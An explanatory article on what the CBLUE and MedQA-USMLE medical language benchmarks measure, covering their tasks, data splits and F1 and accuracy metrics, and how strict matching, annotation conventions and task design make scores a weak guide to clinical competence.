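# What medical language benchmarks such as CBLUE and MedQA-USMLE measure, and where they mislead about clinical competence

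## The two benchmarks and the measures they use

Researchers use CBLUE and MedQA-USMLE to compare language models on medical material. CBLUE, the Chinese Biomedical Language Understanding Evaluation, went online on 1 April 2021 and consists of eight text-processing tasks in Chinese, such as finding the names of diseases in a sentence. MedQA-USMLE contains 12,723 English multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Researchers often cite scores on such tests as evidence that a model has medical knowledge, or even that it reasons like a physician. How well a score supports these claims depends on the tasks the model had to perform.

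A benchmark is a fixed set of items, each a question or a piece of text, with the answers that count as correct and a rule for scoring a model's answers. The answer that counts as correct for an item is its gold label, and in a multiple-choice test the gold labels make up the answer key. Gold labels are human judgements and can be mistaken. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in the paper that introduced CBLUE that some of its labels are wrong, even though doctors and other domain experts annotated the data.

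Benchmarks normally divide their items into three sets. The model learns from the training set, its developers choose between versions and settings on the development set, and they report only the score on the test set. CBLUE's task of finding medical terms has 15,000 training items, 5,000 development items and 3,000 test items. MedQA-USMLE has 10,178, 1,272 and 1,273. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) explain in *Model validation in machine learning* that a model adapts to the items it trains on, so its success on them does not show how well it will do on new ones. Success on the development set does not show this either, because the developers picked the version that did best on it. Baygin and colleagues add that a clean split supports claims only about the kind of new items it includes. A random division of exam questions, like MedQA's, shows how a model handles new questions from the same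 sources, but not how it handles new patients or new hospitals.

### From GLUE to CBLUE and MedQA

CBLUE takes its layout from GLUE, a benchmark of general English. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) write that they built GLUE because most language systems then handled a single task and struggled with text from outside their own domain. They put nine existing tasks on one platform. These include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another. The training sets ranged from 634 items to about 393,000. They deliberately included small sets to favour models that can apply what they have learned elsewhere. Developers ran their model on the test items and uploaded its answers to a website for scoring. The organisers kept the gold labels private for some of the tasks. A public leaderboard ranked the systems by the unweighted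 average of their task scores.

By 2019, several groups had adapted language models to biomedical text, but they had tested them on different datasets, or on slightly different portions of the same one, which made fair comparison difficult. *Transfer Learning in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Peng, Yan and Lu, 2019) describes this problem and introduces BLUE, a benchmark that groups ten existing English datasets under five tasks and, like GLUE, gives each model one overall score.

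Before CBLUE, Chinese had no comparable benchmark. CHIP, an annual conference on health information processing in China, released datasets for its competitions, but some became unavailable after the competitions ended. Zhang and colleagues built CBLUE by collecting several of these datasets, adding others from Alibaba's search engine KUAKE, converting everything to one file format and opening a leaderboard. The extraction tasks use medical textbooks and clinical practice guides, with much of the material about children's diseases. One classification task uses the eligibility criteria of studies in the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry. Other tasks use patients' questions from an online forum and KUAKE search queries. Only one task uses hospital records, and there the model receives just the final diagnosis, a phrase of a few words, without the history, examination or test results that led to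 it.

MedQA is older than CBLUE and simpler in form. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a collection of questions from real and mock medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. MedQA-USMLE is the US part. Most of its questions open with a vignette, a short written patient case. In one, a 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days after unprotected sex on holiday, his urine contains white blood cells, and a culture grows nothing. The model must pick the most likely cause from four options, and the correct answer is *Chlamydia trachomatis*. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models and found that MedQA was the most used dataset.

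The table lists what the model receives in each task, what it must produce, and the measure that turns its answers into a score.

| Task family | Dataset | Input | Output | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity extraction | CMeEE (CBLUE) | A textbook sentence | Every medical term in it, each with one of nine types, such as disease, drug or body part | Strict micro-F1 |
| Relation extraction | CMeIE (CBLUE) | A textbook sentence | Every linked pair of terms and the relation between them, such as leprosy, prevention, rifampicin | Strict micro-F1 |
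| Diagnosis normalisation | CHIP-CDN (CBLUE) | A diagnosis in a hospital doctor's wording | The matching term or terms in a standard list of diseases | Micro-F1 |
| Sentence classification | CHIP-CTC (CBLUE) | One entry condition of a clinical trial, such as "Age: > 80" | One of 44 categories | Macro-F1 |
| Intent classification | KUAKE-QIC (CBLUE) | A search query | One of 11 intents, such as diagnosis or treatment plan | Accuracy |
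| Sentence similarity | CHIP-STS (CBLUE) | Two patient questions | Same meaning or not | Macro-F1 |
| Relevance grading | KUAKE-QTR, KUAKE-QQR (CBLUE) | A query with a page title, or two queries | A grade for how well they match | Accuracy |
| Exam questions | MedQA-USMLE | A question, usually with a vignette, and four options | One option | Accuracy |

"Strict" means that an extracted fact is correct only if every part of it exactly matches the gold label. A term with the right type but one extra word counts as an error.

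### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label. It suits a test in which every item has one correct answer. Random guessing on four-option questions gives an accuracy of about 0.25, so the baseline for MedQA-USMLE is 0.25 rather than zero.

Extraction needs something else, because a sentence may contain no facts or a dozen, and the model decides how many to output. Suppose a batch of text holds 16 gold labels, and a model outputs 10 facts, of which 8 are right. Precision is the share of outputs that are right, 8/10 = 0.80. Recall is the share of gold labels that the model found, 8/16 = 0.50. Someone relying on this output would meet few false entries but would miss half of what the text contains. F1 combines the two figures through their harmonic mean:

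F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30 = 0.62

An ordinary average would give 0.65, which is almost the same. The ordinary average and F1 differ more when precision and recall are far apart. If the model output a single fact and got it right, precision would be 1.00 and recall 0.06. The ordinary average would then be 0.53, but F1 would be 0.12.

With *k* right outputs among *n* outputs and *m* gold labels, the formula shortens to 2*k*/(*n* + *m*), so swapping *n* and *m* does not change the score. A model that outputs 16 facts, 8 of them right, against 10 gold labels also scores 0.62, although its errors are mostly inventions and the first model's were mostly omissions. Those two kinds of error can have quite different consequences in a patient's drug list, but F1 weighs them equally.

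For a task with several classes, micro-F1 pools the outputs and gold labels of all classes and computes a single F1 score. Macro-F1 computes a separate F1 for each class and takes the unweighted average, so a class with ten items counts as much as a class with a thousand.

If a test has 90 items of a common class and 10 of a rare one, a program that always answers with the common class has an accuracy of 0.90. For the common class, its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 1.00, so its F1 is 0.95. For the rare class, which it never finds, its F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.47. Micro-F1 is 0.90, the same as accuracy, so it does not reveal the failure on the rare class. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) proves that micro-F1 equals accuracy whenever every item has exactly one class and the model picks exactly one. Each mistake adds one false positive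 to the class the model chose and one false negative to the class it should have chosen, so pooled precision and pooled recall both equal the share of correct answers.

The gap can also appear with a less crude program. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* gives a three-class example with a micro-F1 of 0.87, while the F1 scores of the separate classes are 0.31, 0.93 and 0.83, which average about 0.69.

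Papers use the name macro-F1 for two different formulas. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other, which Opitz also describes, averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same answers. CBLUE uses the first formula, so each of the 44 categories in its trial-criteria task counts for 1/44 of the score, however few items it has. CBLUE's query-intent task also sorts short texts into categories but is scored by accuracy, so frequent intents dominate the score.

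### Fine-tuning and few-shot prompting

A score also reflects how the developers prepared the model. Developers first pre-train a language model on large amounts of ordinary text, where it learns to predict missing or following words. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task. The model answers a training item, and a program measures how far the answer is from the gold label, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error.

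Zhang and colleagues obtained CBLUE's first results in this way from 11 Chinese models, including a version of Google's BERT with 110 million parameters. They gave each model a small output layer fitted to the task. For query intent, the layer scores each of the 11 categories, and the highest-scoring category is the answer. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned similar models for MedQA. Their system retrieved textbook passages, combined them with the question and each option in turn, and chose the option with the highest score.

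Few-shot prompting does not change the model's parameters. The tester writes a few solved items into the model's input, adds the new item at the end, and reads the answer from the text the model generates. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, likewise distinguish methods that train a model on medical data from methods used only when it answers. They give chain-of-thought prompting, which prompts the model to write out intermediate steps before its conclusion, as an example of the second kind.

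A model fine-tuned on CBLUE's extraction tasks trains on thousands of gold labels and can learn the annotators' habits, such as whether they count "acute" as part of a disease's name. Strict scoring rewards following those habits. A prompted model sees only a handful of examples, so it can lose points over a boundary that would not matter to a clinician. The two models may therefore score differently on the same test items for reasons that have little to do with medical knowledge.

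### Clinical competence and Miller's pyramid

For a language model, clinical competence would mean the ability to gather information, judge, act and communicate safely in the care of real patients. Medical educators have long disagreed about how to define it for people. In *Defining and Assessing Professional Competence*, Epstein and Hundert (2002) include communication, technical skill, reasoning, emotions and values alongside knowledge, and insist that all of these be used habitually in daily practice. In their example, a student who can take a history, suture well, name the parts of the gallbladder and draw the chemical pathway of bilirubin may still fail to diagnose and manage a patient with gallstones. They also tie competence to setting, since new chest pain in a well-insured executive in an emergency department requires different skills from similar symptoms in a homeless woman who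 gets occasional care at an inner-city clinic.

Medical schools often classify their examinations using the four-level pyramid from Miller (1990), *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*. Miller held that no single method of assessment could capture the complexity of medical practice. The base of the pyramid, "knows", is the recall of facts. "Knows how" is the ability to apply them to a problem, for example on paper. "Shows how" requires a demonstration under controlled conditions, often with an actor playing the patient. "Does", at the top, is what a doctor does in ordinary practice, which examiners can assess only from sources such as records, patients' outcomes or observation at work. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, places both multiple-choice tests and simulations below "does". He also calls the assumption that assessments of actual practice reflect routine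 performance much better "sensible but still unproved".

A written test can assess whether someone "knows how", but only if its questions set the right kind of task. According to van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010), in *The assessment of professional competence*, what an exam measures depends more on the task than on the answer format. A multiple-choice question can require reasoning if it starts from a case, and written certifying exams in the US and Canada have moved entirely to short cases for this reason. MedQA-USMLE also uses cases. Jin and colleagues found that 98 of 100 sampled questions presented a patient's condition, compared with 25 of 100 sampled from mainland China, where most questions asked for a single piece of knowledge.

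CBLUE tests a lower level of competence. Peng, Li and colleagues place recognizing medical terms and converting them to standard vocabulary at "knows", and classification and triage at "knows how". The second placement is generous for CBLUE, because sorting a trial's eligibility criteria under "age" or "laboratory examinations" doesn't involve deciding which patient needs care first. Zhang and colleagues list medical dialogue and diagnosis among the tasks their benchmark does not cover.

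A human candidate's written score gives some information about the higher levels. Van der Vleuten and colleagues cite evidence that written tests largely predict results in staged clinical examinations. Epstein and Hundert report that scores on Canadian licensing exams correlated with later appropriate prescribing, screening and referral, though those exams also included encounters with simulated patients. They also mention studies in which staged and multiple-choice results did not correlate. All of this evidence comes from people, and Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that an exam refined over decades on human candidates works as the same proxy when a language model takes it. They want hospitals to use real clinical data to check each benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is said to measure.

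## Extracting medical facts and mapping diagnoses to standard terms

Three of CBLUE's eight tasks, CMeEE, CMeIE and CHIP-CDN, require a model to turn free text into database entries, which have practical uses in hospitals. Zhang and colleagues note that one diagnosis may have hundreds of synonyms, so anyone who wants to count heart attacks or pay the bills for them must first map "MI" and "heart attack" to the standard term "myocardial infarction".

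### CMeEE: finding medical terms

CMeEE's text comes from 938 files of textbooks and practice guides covering 504 common childhood diseases. The model reads one sentence and must list every term that belongs to one of nine types: disease, clinical manifestation, drug, medical equipment, medical procedure, body part, examination item, microorganism or hospital department.

In CMeEE, a clinical manifestation may contain other labelled terms, but for the other eight types only the longest term counts (Li and Zhu, 2026, *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks*). One example in the paper is a sentence about SARS reporting that children's cell counts did not fall markedly compared with those of adults. The gold labels include "cell decline" as a clinical manifestation and, inside it, "cell" as a body part, but they do not record that the children had no marked decline. CMeEE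 tests which terms a sentence mentions, and none of its nine types distinguishes a finding the patient has from one the sentence rules out.

Zhang and colleagues report 32 annotators, but the groups they list add up to 34: 22 master's students in computer science, six medical doctors, four specialists in biomedical informatics and the two hospital experts who wrote the guidelines. After two practice rounds, two people labelled each record independently, software compared their labels, and the medical experts discussed the disagreements with them. The reported agreement is a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

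High agreement means the annotators applied the guidelines the same way, and some of the guidelines are conventions. In the gold labels, "blood biochemical analysis" is an examination item, and two of CBLUE's first models lost the point by labelling it a procedure. Chromosome deletions, translocations and inversions count as clinical symptoms, though they are changes in a chromosome, not something a patient feels. A doctor who had never seen the guidelines would probably lose points on such items too.

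### CMeIE: linking terms into facts

CMeIE uses the same kind of text but adds 109 common diseases to 518 childhood ones. Its sentences, which number about 28,000, contain nearly 75,000 facts, each a triple of subject, relation and object. A fixed scheme allows 53 relations and sets the types of term each can join. "Drug treatment", for example, has a disease as its subject and a drug as its object. Ten relations are kinds of synonymy, and the other 43 include chemotherapy, the stage of a disease and the hospital department that treats it. The training set has 14,339 items, the development set 3,585 and the test set 4,482.

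Zhang and colleagues count twenty annotators, again mostly computer science students. The annotators followed the same procedure as for CMeEE, but as an extra check, a program tagged likely diseases and drugs in the text, which helped them notice terms they had overlooked. Their agreement was 0.83.

The first systems for CMeIE worked in two steps. One model found the candidate subjects and objects, and a second decided which relation, if any, held between each pair. The second model could not recover a term that the first had missed. A triple counts as correct only if its subject, relation and object all match the gold triple. If a system got each part right nine times out of ten, and its errors were independent, it would get 73% of triples right. This helps explain why the best of these first systems reached an F1 of 0.56 on CMeIE, compared with 0.62 on CMeEE.

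A triple can match the gold label and still misstate the sentence. One CMeIE sentence reports a study in which load-reducing shoes did not help patients with osteoarthritis of the medial (inner) knee. The gold triple is "medial knee osteoarthritis, adjuvant therapy, load-reducing shoes". PCL-MedBERT, a model pre-trained on medical text, and RoBERTa-wwm-ext, a general Chinese model, both left out "medial" and received no credit. Including it would have matched the gold label, but a clinician would still have objected to listing shoes that did not help as a treatment. If a model had returned no triple because of the "not", strict matching would have counted that as a missed fact.

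In another sentence, anxiety and depression are described as highly correlated with insomnia. The gold triple links anxiety to insomnia with a relation whose Chinese name means "related (leading to)", which turns a correlation into something close to a cause. Anyone building a medical knowledge base from these triples would need a separate step to recover the sentences' original meaning.

### Boundary errors and strict matching

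In *PromptCBLUE*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) rewrote CBLUE's tasks as written instructions for large language models. They fine-tuned Baichuan-13B, an open Chinese model with 13 billion parameters, and examined its errors on 400 test items from a revised version of CMeEE. Of the 1,996 terms the model returned, 71.3% had the right text and type, 11.4% had wrong boundaries, 5.2% had the wrong type, and 13.1% were not terms under the guidelines. (The published shares total 101%.) The model also missed 13.6% of the terms in the answer key entirely.

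Wrong gold labels probably explain few of these errors. When Zhu and colleagues had medical annotators re-examine a sample from every task, the annotators judged 0.9% of the labels wrong on average. The problem may have been larger in the original CMeEE, since Zhang and colleagues list annotation mistakes among the major reasons their models failed there.

One test sentence advises parents to cut a sick child's nails to stop the child scratching the rash open and infecting it. The gold label is "scratching the rash", but the model returned only "rash". F1 counts this boundary error twice, with "rash" as a false output and "scratching the rash" as a missed gold label. By a rough estimate from the published shares, about 1,423 of the model's terms were exactly right and about 228 had wrong boundaries. If each term with a wrong boundary or type corresponds to one gold label, the test items contain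 roughly 2,030 gold labels, and the model's F1 is about 0.71. Accepting the boundary errors as correct would raise precision from 71% to about 83% and F1 to about 0.82.

Whether these boundary errors are acceptable depends on the use. Someone searching a textbook for passages about rashes loses little when the entry reads "rash". From the same sentence, the model also returned "cut" as a medical procedure, where the gold label was the whole phrase about cutting the child's nails short. An entry that reads "cut" is of little use to anyone. In a patient's record, a boundary error that dropped "left" or "no" could change what the next doctor does.

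An outright omission can matter more than either. One sentence advises against antihistamines because they can dry out a patient's secretions. Baichuan-13B failed to return "dry discharge", so its output omits the reason for avoiding the drug. The strict score counts this as one missed label, the same as missing "scratching the rash".

Later models still make boundary errors. Lv, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GLM4-9B, another open Chinese model, on the revised CMeEE and classified its 641 errors. In 65.2% of them, the model's term overlapped a gold term but began or ended in the wrong place, sometimes with the wrong type as well. About half of these were off by at most two tokens, the units of text a model processes, which in Chinese are often one or two characters long.

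The required answer format also affected the score. Lv and colleagues trained the same model to answer in three formats. Its F1 was 0.76 when it put square brackets around each term in the sentence, 0.74 when it gave a list of numbered positions, and 0.70 when it used HTML-style tags. This six-point range reflects no difference in medical knowledge, yet it is as wide as many gaps between competing models.

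The final version of Lv and colleagues' system, which trained on four datasets and used a second model to filter out doubtful terms, scored 0.77 on the revised CMeEE. DeepSeek-R1, a general model with no training on the task, scored 0.52. On a Chinese dataset of anatomical sites that Lv's system had not trained on, it scored 0.42 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.41. Most of the 25-point lead on CMeEE seems to have come from learning that dataset's labelling conventions, which the anatomical dataset did not share.

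An obvious remedy is to give credit for near misses. *MedStruct-S* (Li, Wang and Qian, 2026) scores the same outputs with and without that credit. The benchmark has 3,582 scanned pages of Chinese clinical reports from care programmes for cancer patients, converted to text by software that introduces reading errors. The model has to find each heading and its entry. The best model, a fine-tuned Baichuan-M2-32B, scored 0.69 when both had to match exactly and 0.79 when near matches counted.

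Looser matching risks accepting dangerous errors. For strings shorter than ten characters, Li and colleagues accept an answer if it is at least 80% similar to the gold text, based on the number of characters one would have to change. Under this rule "725mg" matches "125mg", since only one character in five differs. The rule doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones, so a hospital that wants to know about dosage errors has to count them separately.

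In *MedStruct-S*, one very high score also comes mostly from empty fields. In one task, the model receives a page and a heading and must return the entry, or "NULL" if there is none. A fine-tuned Qwen3-14B was right on 93% of all questions, but on only 64% of those that had an entry. Li and colleagues found that such models tend to answer "NULL" when the entry is hard to locate, and that they cut entries short, for example returning "311" instead of "311 Area". MacBERT, a much smaller model that marks the answer on the page instead of writing it out, was right on 75% of the questions that had an entry, though its overall score was lower.

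### CHIP-CDN: from a doctor's phrase to ICD-10

Zhang and colleagues sampled the diagnosis lines for CHIP-CDN from the records of several large Chinese hospitals, across departments. They left out every phrase that a common dictionary of medical synonyms already covered, so the remaining items are ones that a simple lookup cannot handle. A model that fails on 40% of them would therefore fail on a smaller share of a hospital's ordinary diagnoses.

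The annotators were employees of Yidu Cloud, a Chinese health technology company, and all had clinical qualifications. The data went through one round of labelling and a full review, and senior terminology experts then inspected a random sample. Zhang and colleagues report no agreement figure for this task, so it is unclear how often two qualified people would choose the same terms, or what score a perfect model would be likely to get. The training set has 6,000 items, the development set 2,000 and the test set about 10,000.

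The answers must come from the Beijing clinical edition of ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases. ICD-10 has more than 30,000 disease terms, too many to compare closely with every phrase, so the first models worked in stages. A search step picked 200 candidate terms, a ranking model scored each candidate against the doctor's phrase, and another model predicted how many terms the answer should contain. The score is an F1 over pairs of phrase and term, pooled across the test set. The best of these models reached 0.59.

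One diagnosis reads "possible nodule metastasis in the right lung". It has three gold terms: "space-occupying lesion of the lung", "secondary malignant neoplasm of the lung" and "metastatic tumour". Suppose a model returns the first two and misses the third. Its precision is 2/2 and its recall is 2/3, so for this item

F1 = 2 × 1.00 × 0.67 / (1.00 + 0.67) = 0.80

The result is the same whichever of the three terms the model misses. But omitting "metastatic tumour" loses little information, because "secondary malignant neoplasm" already means a tumour that has spread from elsewhere, while omitting "space-occupying lesion" removes the only term that does not imply cancer.

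The full answer scores an F1 of 1.00, but none of its three terms keeps the doctor's word "possible". The coded record therefore lists a secondary cancer as if someone had confirmed it, and omits the side of the body. A cautious coder who returned only "space-occupying lesion of the lung" would score 0.50. The same loss occurs in another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, where a nodule under the pleura (the lining of the lung) in the left upper lung, "to be examined", becomes a "space-occupying lesion within the pleural space".

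Errors of very different clinical seriousness can also receive the same score. For a patient with gastritis and a tumour that had spread to the bone, the gold terms are secondary malignant tumour of bone, metastatic tumour and gastritis. RoBERTa-wwm-ext and PCL-MedBERT each returned three terms, including the last two of these, for an F1 of 0.67. In place of the bone metastasis, RoBERTa-wwm-ext gave "reflux gastritis", a stomach complaint, while PCL-MedBERT gave "pelvic tumour", which is at least a tumour in a plausible place. For a spinal cord injury at C3-4, in the neck, both models answered "spinal cord injury" and dropped the level, which largely determines whether the patient can move the arms or breathe unaided.

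PromptCBLUE uses the same phrases but sets an easier task. A list of 30,000 terms does not fit into a prompt, so Zhu and colleagues supply a short list of candidates with every item. They retrieve 10 to 30 wrong terms that share words with the phrase, add the correct terms in 80% of cases, and shuffle the list. The model only has to select the correct terms or answer that none of them fits. In the example in their appendix, the doctor's phrase describes a narrowed aortic arch and poor heart function. The correct candidates include "coarctation of the aorta" and "cardiac insufficiency". The wrong ones include "male hypogonadism" and an underactive pituitary gland, which are on the list because their Chinese names also contain the words for "low function". Knowing which organs the terms refer to is enough to rule these out.

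GPT-4 scored 0.86 on this version. That doesn't show that it codes diagnoses better than CBLUE's first models, which scored 0.59 but had to find the right term among tens of thousands. Even scores for the same product can differ widely. ChatGPT scored 0.61 in Zhu and colleagues' test and 0.31 in the one by Li and Zhu, who also gave it retrieved candidates. Zhu and colleagues showed it ten solved examples and used their own test set, whereas Li and Zhu normally showed it two and used the development set. The model behind ChatGPT may also have changed between the tests. Anyone who quotes a CHIP-CDN score should also report how the model got its candidate terms.

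### Extraction and coding in 2025 and 2026

CMeEE and CMeIE contain no patient records, but several recent studies test the same skills on real ones. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 open models on about 4,000 pathology and radiology reports from hospitals in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic. The models had to fill in fixed fields, such as the size of a tumour or the number of strokes visible on a scan. The reports covered six groups of diseases, and for four of them the researchers also measured how well human annotators agreed.

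On average, the best models scored close to the annotators' level of agreement. They scored 0.81 on melanoma reports, where the annotators' agreement was 0.76, and 0.85 on brain scans, where it was 0.88. These averages hide large differences between fields. The table gives the score of the top-ranked model for each disease.

| Field | Model | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of a melanoma | 0.96 | 0.85 |
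| Ulceration of a melanoma | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Any stroke visible in the brain | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Size of a sarcoma | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Number of strokes in the cerebellum | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Dead tissue in a sarcoma | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| More than one primary melanoma | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Report revision (melanoma) | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Spaanderman and colleagues found that the models did well on values that a report states outright, such as a measurement in millimetres, but were weaker on fields that require context or information from several parts of the report. Some of these fields matter for treatment. For instance, pathologists use the amount of dead tissue to grade a sarcoma.

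The comparison with people also favours the models somewhat. The researchers compared each model's answers with the consensus the annotators reached after discussion, but compared the annotators with one another before it. Two people who each make occasional mistakes will usually agree less with each other than either does with the corrected answer. A model that matches the level of agreement between annotators may therefore be less accurate than a single careful annotator.

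Medical training did not help. The three models specialised for medicine averaged 0.73, while small and medium-sized general models averaged 0.77. Zhu and colleagues had similarly found on PromptCBLUE that medically trained models did no better after fine-tuning than general ones of the same size. Extraction seems to depend mostly on careful reading and following a scheme, so a high score is weak evidence that a model knows much medicine.

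Some models answer questions about patient records very accurately. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients screened or treated for breast cancer. Within one family of DeepSeek models, accuracy rose from 50.4% with 7 billion parameters to 94.8% with 70 billion. But a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached 91.1%, so size alone did not determine accuracy.

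Coding from a whole note is harder than coding from a diagnosis line because the model first has to find the diagnoses. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3-70B on synthetic clinical notes, which imitate real ones without exposing patient data. The model's F1 for exact ICD-10 codes rose from 0.18 to 0.70. Its F1 for the broad disease category was 0.86, so many of the wrong codes were in the right category. When the model also had to identify the passage that justified the exact code, its F1 fell to 0.63. The test notes were also synthetic, and real notes may well be messier.

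A high score on any of these tests supports a fairly specific use, filling in a fixed set of fields or codes from existing text while people check the fields on which the model is weak. Checking would be less work if the model could indicate which of its answers were doubtful, but F1 does not measure whether it can. Li and Zhu asked ChatGPT for its confidence on the revised CMeEE and got an average of 82.2 for its correct answers and 81.9 for its wrong ones. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so a hospital would have to run the same check itself on a newer model.

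The scores also don't justify trusting a model to judge the text it reads. A model can reproduce every gold label even when the record contains a wrong diagnosis, lists a treatment that failed, or omits an important part of the patient's history. *CareTransition-Audit* (2026) tests whether models notice missing information. Eleven models and a clinician answered 46 questions about each of 50 hospital discharge summaries, to establish whether the summary contained what the next doctor would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the clinician most closely, on 80% of the answers. But most answers were "yes", and the two would have agreed on about 61% by chance, so its kappa was only 0.50. On the questions about the patient's history and admission examination, kappa was close to zero for all eleven models, which regularly failed to notice what the admission notes had left out.

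## Classifying medical text and judging whether sentences match

CBLUE's other five tasks require one label per item. In CHIP-CTC and KUAKE-QIC, the model assigns a short text to a category. In CHIP-STS, KUAKE-QQR and KUAKE-QTR, it judges how closely two short texts match. The table gives one of Zhang and colleagues' examples for each task, with the scores of their best model and of people.

| Task | Item | Gold label | Metric | Best model, 2021 | People |
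|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIP-CTC | "Blood glucose < 2.7 mmol/L" | Laboratory examinations | Macro-F1 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| KUAKE-QIC | "Which department should patients with stomachache visit?" | Medical advice | Accuracy | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| CHIP-STS | What should people with diabetes eat? / What is the recommended diet for diabetes? | Same meaning | Macro-F1 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| KUAKE-QQR | What causes children's snoring? / What makes children snore? | 2 (closest match) | Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.89 |
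| KUAKE-QTR | Query: symptoms of vitamin B deficiency / Title: major symptoms of vitamin B deficiency | 3 (closest match) | Accuracy | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The people in the last column had no medical experience. Zhang and colleagues had three of them work through practice items and correct their mistakes until they mastered the task, then scored their majority vote on test items. That vote beat all 11 models on every task. A model that matches it may well be useful, but its score is poor evidence of clinical competence, since lay people reach the same score after some practice.

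### CHIP-CTC: sorting the entry criteria of clinical trials

A clinical trial's registration lists criteria for including and excluding patients. Each CHIP-CTC item is one of these criteria, and the model assigns it to one of 44 categories.

Zong, Yang and colleagues (2021) developed the categories in *Semantic categorization of Chinese eligibility criteria in clinical trials*. They took the English versions of 19,185 criteria from the Chinese registry and deleted the numbers, comparison signs and units, which sometimes confused their software. One program then tagged the medical concepts in each sentence, and another grouped sentences with similar tags into 295 clusters. Two biomedical researchers reviewed the clusters and merged them into the final 44 categories.

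The categories therefore describe what a criterion is about. Zhang and colleagues give the task a much more ambitious goal, "to predict whether a subject meets a clinical trial or not", but the model receives no patient data. To apply the blood glucose criterion in the table, a screening program would have to find the patient's latest reading, check its units, compare it with 2.7, and determine whether a lower value admits the patient or rules them out. CHIP-CTC tests none of these steps, and the correct answer would still be "laboratory examinations" if the criterion read "> 2.7".

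A 2018 competition that Zong and colleagues mention came much closer to real screening. Systems received the full medical records of 288 patients with diabetes and had to work out which patients met 13 criteria. The best system relied on hand-written rules and reached a micro-F1 of 0.91. However, its developers knew the 13 criteria in advance, whereas a registry contains tens of thousands of criteria in many different wordings.

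The correct answers in CHIP-CTC's sorting task depend partly on convention. A criterion about heavy smokers and people who abuse alcohol has the gold label "addictive behaviour", although the 44 categories also include "smoking status", "alcohol use" and "multiple", which is for sentences that combine several topics. The gold label is "multiple" for a criterion about patients with repeated abdominal operations or extensive adhesions (internal scar tissue), and RoBERTa-wwm-ext and PCL-MedBERT were both marked wrong for answering "therapy or surgery". For cancer that had spread to the central nervous system, both models answered "disease", which is true but not specific enough to match the gold label, "neoplasm status".

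The two main annotators reached a kappa of 0.99. They had a lot of practice, because they labelled 20,000 of the sentences in batches of 1,000 and discussed their disagreements after each batch.

Rare categories have a large effect on macro-F1 because it weights all categories equally. In Zong and colleagues' sample, 23% of the criteria were about diseases and only 12 sentences were about nursing. With similar shares, CHIP-CTC's 10,000 test items would include about 2,340 disease criteria and six nursing criteria. Missing one nursing criterion would then lower the nursing score as much as missing 390 disease criteria would lower the disease score.

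Sorting of this kind now generally seems to work well. *Artificial intelligence in clinical trial participant recruitment and retention*, a review, reports a pooled F1 of 0.92 for classifying criteria. Some of that work involved telling criteria apart from ordinary clinical statements, which is probably easier than choosing among 44 categories.

Sorting criteria is still a useful first step, because a program can use a criterion's category, such as laboratory tests, to find the relevant part of a patient's record. If it searches the wrong part and misses a reason for exclusion, the trial may enrol someone the treatment could harm. If it wrongly rejects a patient, that person loses a chance of treatment and the trial recruits more slowly. Neither F1 score shows which of these errors a model would cause more often.

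### KUAKE-QIC: one intent for each query

KUAKE-QIC sorts queries into 11 intents: diagnosis, cause, treatment plan, medical advice, test results, description of a disease, consequences, precautions, effects, cost and "other". Six medical graduates employed by Alibaba labelled the queries, with an agreement of 0.92. Each query gets only one intent, even if the user asks two things.

In one query, a user asks why an older person has a systolic blood pressure of 160 and a diastolic pressure of only 40-odd, and how to treat it. The gold label is "treatment". All three models that Zhang and colleagues show for this query answered "diagnosis" and got no credit, although each identified half of what the user asked. "Diagnosis" was a reasonable guess, because it is the gold label for a similar query from someone who asks why they feel weak every morning. "Cause" would also have been defensible.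 A doctor would want to know the cause before choosing a treatment, since drugs that lower the systolic pressure may also lower the diastolic pressure, which is already low.

Zhang and colleagues attribute almost half of the errors they examined on this task to colloquial wording or to several indicative words in one query, which they say mislead the model. In the blood pressure query, the supposedly misleading words are a question the user wanted answered. Allowing several gold labels for such queries would remove the problem.

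Zhu and colleagues changed the task for PromptCBLUE. Each prompt lists only some of the intents, and the model can answer that none of them fits. In one item, the user asks whether three medicinal herbs can be steeped in alcohol. The options include "precautions", the gold label in the original dataset for a question about whether a pregnant woman can eat durian. But the gold label for the herb question is "none of these", and a fine-tuned Baichuan-13B was marked wrong for answering "effects". Across the test set, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model had an F1 of only 0.60 on "none of these", its lowest for any label.

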